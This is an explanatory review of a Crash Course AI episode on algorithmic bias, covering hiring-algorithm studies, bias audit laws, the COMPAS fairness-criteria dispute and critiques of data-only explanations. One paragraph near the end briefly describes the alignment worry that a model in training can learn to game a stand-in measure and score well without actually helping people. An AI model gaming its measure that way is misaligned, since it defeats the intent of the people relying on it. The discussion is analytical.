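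This is discouraging for Jabrils' first step, understanding that algorithms will be biased. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were swayed by them. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than they were without AI. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting task that measures unconscious links, here between race and status. They seemed to choose up to 13 percentage points more candidates who did not fit the stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

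Professional recruiters in Denmark did better. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. An algorithm recommended 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters could review the list and then search the CV database for more people, or skip the list and only search. Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means equal chances.

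| How candidates were chosen | Women's chance divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm's top recommendations, with no human review | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who ignored the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list, all candidates contacted | 0.85 |
| – candidates they took from the list | 0.79 |
| – candidates they found in their own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the jobs rather than the method. The comparison is also with everyone whose CV was available, not just people qualified for the job, so some of the gap could reflect the different occupations that men and women work in.

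In the American experiment, Wilson and colleagues' participants could choose only from the five people they were shown, whereas the Danish recruiters could look for candidates the algorithm had not suggested, and came closest to equal chances when they did. A human check may work better when the reviewer can go beyond the system's list, though neither study tested this directly.

Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters would not take it into account. The algorithm still favoured men, possibly because it had learned from earlier decisions, when recruiters could see names and photos. To measure this bias, Kaya and Bogers had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names. This worked well, but inferring age or disability from names would be far less reliable.

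### Testing algorithms like medicines

Jabrils is wrong, even for 2019, when he says of the proposal to test algorithms as medicines are tested, "There's nothing like that in the works yet." The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease, in April 2018 after a trial with 900 patients. Outside medicine, members of Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019. It would have made large companies assess their high-risk systems for bias and inaccuracy, but Congress never voted on it.

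Canada had gone further with its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019 and gave federal departments a year to comply. Before launching a system that helps make decisions about people, a department has to assess the system's likely impact and test its data for unintended bias. The directive covers only the federal government, so a Canadian version of HireMe! would not have been subject to it.

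New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to Jabrils' suggestion of comparing recommendations for different groups. The city passed it in December 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023), employers that use automated hiring tools must tell candidates, and must complete a bias audit in the year before they use the tool. They must also publish figures on how people of different sexes and races fare. The audits don't have to cover age, which is the subject of both Jabrils' HireMe! example and the largest claim against Workday. The law also doesn't require employers to stop using a tool after a bad result.

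DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*. The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and in November 2026 the law firm WilmerHale warned clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect the department to enforce the law more aggressively generally.

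Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024. It would have required businesses to assess high-risk systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The legislature delayed it, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026. In May, before the law took effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027.

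The new law mainly deals with individual cases. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), businesses must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, such as whether to hire them. If the decision goes against them, they are entitled to an explanation within 30 days, and can correct false information and ask for a human to reconsider. John-Green-bot could correct an error in his application but not the 24% prediction, because the right to correct facts does not extend to predictions and scores (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). An explanation of one rejection is also unlikely to reveal that the system disadvantages a whole group, unless somebody compares the results for many applicants.

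California rules that start on the same day apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover a business if a reviewer understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that a reviewer could meet all these conditions and still mostly repeat the system's recommendations.

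The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of language models' leanings on workplace questions, notes that the Act classes systems for recruiting and screening candidates as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act also requires them to make overseers aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

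It also deals with the privacy problem that Jabrils calls a "double-edged sword". European law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. As passed in 2024, the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only when other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not work. Developers must limit who has access to the sensitive data, may not pass them on, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. Age and gender, two of Jabrils' three examples of protected classes, do not count as sensitive data, so developers can already use them under the ordinary privacy rules.

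The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Developers of hiring systems will generally certify their own compliance, without the regulator's approval that a drug company needs before it can sell a medicine.

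## What does AI ethics research add, and what did reviewers say?

Jabrils never defines fairness, though the word is in the episode's title. He tells people to check that a system's recommendations are fair and to compare them across groups, but he doesn't say which figures should match. Researchers had been arguing about that question since 2016, largely because of a dispute over software used in American courts.

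### The COMPAS dispute

The software, Northpointe's COMPAS, scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and some judges see the scores when they set bail or pass sentence. For *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, ProPublica reporters looked at arrests that police in Broward County, Florida, had made during 2013 and 2014. They obtained the COMPAS scores of over 7,000 of the people involved and compared them with court records to see who faced new charges within two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. It made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, rating 47.7% of those who did reoffend as lower risk, compared with 28.0% of Black reoffenders.

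The COMPAS questionnaire has no question about race. But Northpointe co-founder Tim Brennan told ProPublica that it is difficult to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, because omitting them reduces accuracy. This makes the problem with correlated features that Jabrils describes harder to solve, since the same facts may both reveal race and help predict arrests.

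Northpointe rejected ProPublica's analysis, arguing that a high-risk rating meant much the same thing for both groups because similar shares of Black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend. Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that both sides had described the scores accurately. They disagreed about the fairness criterion, the condition a system must meet to count as fair. Northpointe's criterion, predictive parity, requires that the people a system flags reoffend at the same rate in every group. ProPublica's criterion, error rate balance, requires that the system wrongly flag the same share of non-reoffenders and miss the same share of reoffenders in every group. Wisconsin's Supreme Court cited the controversy but upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing, according to The Washington Post (2016).

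### Why a test can't satisfy both sides

Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 50 in the first and 20 in the second will reoffend. In each group, a test flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the test flags | 50 | 20 |
| – who reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| – who don't reoffend | 10 | 4 |
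| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The test meets Northpointe's criterion, but a non-reoffender in the first group is four times as likely to get a wrongful flag. The cause is the difference in base rates, the share of each group that reoffends. The second group has fewer reoffenders to catch, so it gets fewer correct flags. If four flags in five must be correct, it also gets fewer wrong ones, and these fall on a larger number of non-reoffenders. Chouldechova's formula expresses this as

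share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

where p is the base rate, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders the test catches. Here v and c are both 0.8 in each group, so the last two parts of the formula multiply to 0.2. The first part is 1 when p is 50% and 0.25 when p is 20%, which gives 20% and 5%.

Closing the gap requires giving up something else. Flagging another 12 people in the second group who won't reoffend would raise its rate of wrongful flags to 20%. But then only 50% of the people flagged there (16 of 32) would reoffend, compared with 80% in the first group. It would also harm 12 people without helping anyone in the first group. Lowering the first group's rate of wrongful flags to 5%, while keeping the share of flagged people who reoffend at 80%, would mean flagging only 20% of its reoffenders.

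In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the same share of flagged defendants had reoffended in each group (predictive parity), and COMPAS had flagged the same share of reoffenders in each, those base rates would have made wrongful flags about 1.6 times as common for Black defendants. ProPublica's figures give a ratio of 1.9, partly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders. The base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable under predictive parity, but they don't explain the whole gap.

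Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They wanted a score of 30% to mean a 30% chance of reoffending in each group, reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders to do so too. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so a panel of judges would face the same conflict as the software.

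Mathematics can't determine which criterion should take priority. Chouldechova points out that the consequences of a score matter, because some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help rather than who gets a harsher penalty. Wrongly flagging someone as high-risk is much less serious if it leads to an offer of drug treatment than if it leads to prison.

Jabrils' suggestion of comparing recommendations between groups comes closest to another criterion, statistical parity, which requires a system to select the same share of each group. A survey by Pessach and Shmueli (2020) relates it to the American "80 percent rule", under which each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The Danish job portal's algorithm would fail this rule with its ratio of 0.70 for women, and the recruiters who ignored its list would just pass with 0.81. But a perfectly accurate system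 can also fail this test if the groups' base rates differ, so someone who follows Jabrils' advice could find a difference between groups and still not know whether the system is unfair.

### Is the bias only in the data?

Jabrils traces all five of his sources of bias to data. Earlier in 2019, Suresh and Guttag argued in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that the term "biased data" covers too many different problems to help solve them. They described six sources of harm, from collecting the data to using the finished system. Their 2021 revision, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, lists seven.

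| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Jabrils' closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data reflect an unfair world | Image searches for "nurse" |
| Representation bias | The data include too few people from some group | Passport photo checker |
| Measurement bias | A recorded fact is a poor or uneven substitute for what matters | Essay scoring, PredPol |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different ones | None |
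| Learning bias | Design choices widen the gap in performance between groups | None |
| Evaluation bias | Unrepresentative tests hide failures | None in this episode, but the cat-and-dog program shows it |
| Deployment bias | People use a system in ways its design didn't allow for | Trusting a result because "the computer said so" |

Jabrils includes deliberate tampering, which Suresh and Guttag do not list. They treat feedback loops as a possible result of watching one group more closely than another.

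Their framework helps show when Jabrils' advice to collect more data on protected classes will work. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women because the data include few women who had one. She adds more of these cases and the model improves. A colleague has a hiring model that marks women down, so he adds many more women's CVs. Nothing changes, because the model learns from people's ratings of applicants and the new CVs come with the same kind of ratings.

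COMPAS relies on arrests as a stand-in for crime. As with PredPol, uneven policing can distort the figures, here by exaggerating the difference between Black and white defendants' reoffending rates. Chouldechova's formula takes these base rates as given. If policing accounts for part of the gap between 51% and 39%, a score could satisfy predictive parity for arrests and still overstate Black defendants' risk of committing a crime.

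COMPAS also illustrates deployment bias, which arises when a system is used for a purpose its designer had not intended. Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. But in 2013, a Wisconsin judge who had seen Paul Zilly's high scores threw out a plea deal in which the prosecutor had recommended a year in jail, and sent Zilly to prison for two years. The judge later reduced the sentence to 18 months and said it would probably have been that length without COMPAS. Better training data would not have prevented the judge from using the scores in sentencing.

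The disagreement over data became a public argument in June 2020. PULSE, a Duke University program that sharpens blurry pictures, had turned a photo of Barack Obama into one of a white man, Synced (2020) reported. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and said the same program would make everyone look African if its training photos came from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, the co-author of Gender Shades, replied that focusing on data alone downplays systemic bias among machine learning researchers, according to the newsletter *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room*. LeCun left Twitter as the argument grew more heated. PULSE's developers also blamed unbalanced training data, but even after they used a more diverse dataset, the program's accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%.

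In *Fuck the Algorithm*, which appeared online in May 2025, Stinson (2022) argues that algorithms themselves can be biased. Stinson attributes the dispute partly to different uses of the word. Addition isn't prejudiced, but Stinson uses "algorithm" to mean a set of rules for a particular task, and the same rules can be harmless in one task and unfair in another. Alphabetical order is a fair way to divide people between registration desks, but in 2020 Toronto-area school boards used it to assign children to online classes and then could not hire teachers quickly enough. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons, even though the names were all correct and nothing in the data needed fixing.

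A rule can also favour a large group because of what it optimises. Suppose 45 people live at mile 0 of a road, 45 at mile 10 and four at mile 20, and a program must place two clinics so that the total distance people travel to them is as short as possible. It will choose miles 0 and 10. The four people at mile 20 must each travel ten miles, although the data are accurate and include everyone. If the program instead had to minimise whichever was longer, the average journey of the 90 or that of the four, it would move the clinic at mile 10 to about mile 16.7. Both averages would then be 3.3 miles, but the total distance would rise from 40 miles to 313. No one can tell from the data alone which arrangement is fairer.

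Stinson's title comes from protests by British students in 2020, when final school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. An algorithm adjusted the grades teachers gave, using each school's past results. If a school had never produced an A*, the top grade, none of its students could get one. Grades fell on average at state schools in poor neighbourhoods and rose at private schools. Stinson says the fault lay in how the model applied a school's record to individuals, since the records were complete. A defender of LeCun's view could reply that other students' results were the wrong data for judging anyone's achievement.

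That reply is weaker against the Toronto case, and Pessach and Shmueli's survey lists an algorithm's objective as a separate cause of unfairness. People still choose the rules and objectives, but Stinson separates who is responsible for a bias from where in the system it occurs. Where it occurs matters more to someone trying to fix the system, and Jabrils gives viewers little reason to look beyond the data.

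Another of Stinson's examples is YouTube's recommendations, which were optimised for watch time and clicks. These might have seemed a reasonable stand-in for viewers' satisfaction, but critics have blamed this approach for leading people to increasingly radical videos. Jabrils' point about stand-in measures also relates to a worry in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment researchers worry that training can produce models that score well without actually helping people. In Jabrils' essay example, students had to work out how to exploit the scoring system, but a model in training can arrive at such a trick by trial and error, even if nobody is trying to cheat.

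### Whether to build the system at all

Some critics think the first question is who chose the problem and who benefits from solving it. Stinson discusses a 2016 study that trained a program to predict "criminality" from photos of faces. Convictions partly reflect whom the police suspect and whom courts believe, so the project's goal favored the police before anyone collected a photo. Stinson also notes that police forces can obtain surveillance tools that the communities they watch cannot.

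Suresh and Guttag accept that it is sometimes better not to deploy a system. *Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts* (2025), a paper about an undergraduate course, says many have argued that using AI to assess defendants before trial is unconstitutional. If they are right, equalising COMPAS's error rates would not make its use before trial acceptable. *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, a letter in a newsletter after the LeCun dispute, similarly argues that a lending system could have entirely unbiased data and still lead to bad outcomes.

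In his story about HireMe!, Jabrils doesn't ask whether *Robots Weekly* should be predicting who will still work there in three years, or whether applicants should have any say in it. Some other courses go further. *We Are AI* (2025) describes a free course for the public that has a module on bias and then encourages participants to express opinions on AI laws. The teaching notes for MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Ethics of AI Bias* argue that adjusting algorithms has not generally solved the problem, and use John Locke's political philosophy to discuss rights and equality.

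Jabrils had only eleven minutes to introduce the subject, so concrete cases of bias were a sensible choice. Blakeley Payne, who wrote an AI ethics curriculum for middle schools, says in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* that she came to the subject through algorithmic bias. She finds such stories useful for showing that technical decisions have social consequences, though she especially values work that also examines the institutions behind them. Jabrils would have needed several minutes to explain the COMPAS results properly, but he could have asked in one sentence whether the police should be using PredPol at all.

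### Reviews and classroom listings

There seems to be no scholarly, press or classroom evaluation of the episode. The closest thing to a review is on Lesson Planet, a catalogue of teaching materials, which recommends the episode for ninth grade (age 14 or so) through higher education. Its reviewer praises the graphics and the easy explanations, lists no cons, and does not mention the episode's errors about PredPol. Lesson Planet suggests inviting a counsellor or psychologist to talk about bias and having groups of students make posters about the five types. No teacher had added a rating.

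Other comments concern the whole series. Lesson Planet's *Crash Course* page calls it an "awesome collection" for classrooms and remote learning. AI4K12 reprints the publisher's description without evaluating it. Unsigned notes on CourseDuck's *Artificial Intelligence* page praise the series for covering ethics and making an advanced subject accessible, but describe it as "not very practical". They also say that it goes too far into fictional ideas about AI and could mislead students, but they don't specify which ideas. The CourseDuck page has no user reviews.

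The episode looks better when compared with the most popular introductory AI courses on YouTube, which almost entirely ignored its subject. Of the 20 courses that Engelmann and colleagues studied, 17 never mentioned ethics, and the other three made only general remarks about it. None addressed discrimination. The courses often used the word "bias", but almost always as a technical term for a number inside a model. The researchers also found seven videos on AI ethics with at least 1,000 views each, which together had about 209,000 views, less than 1% of the total for the 20 courses. Jabrils' episode was too short to be included in the study.

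Nobody appears to have measured what viewers learn from the episode, but an older study gives some idea of what a short lesson on the subject can do. Pierson (2017), in *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, surveyed 87 students in two computer science classes before and after an hour of lecture and discussion. The students had read ProPublica's article beforehand. Afterwards, 92% said at least one of their views had changed, though most described the change as slight. The students became more supportive of transparency and of using algorithms instead of judges to predict reoffending.

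They also became more willing to let a course recommendation program use students' gender, even if this meant recommending fewer science classes to women. Pierson had not expected this. One possible reason is that the lecture explained how other features can reveal gender anyway, much as Jabrils does with zip codes. Learning about the conflict between fairness criteria hardly changed students' opinion of COMPAS. Most still considered it unfair, and their answers were slightly more spread out after the class than before.
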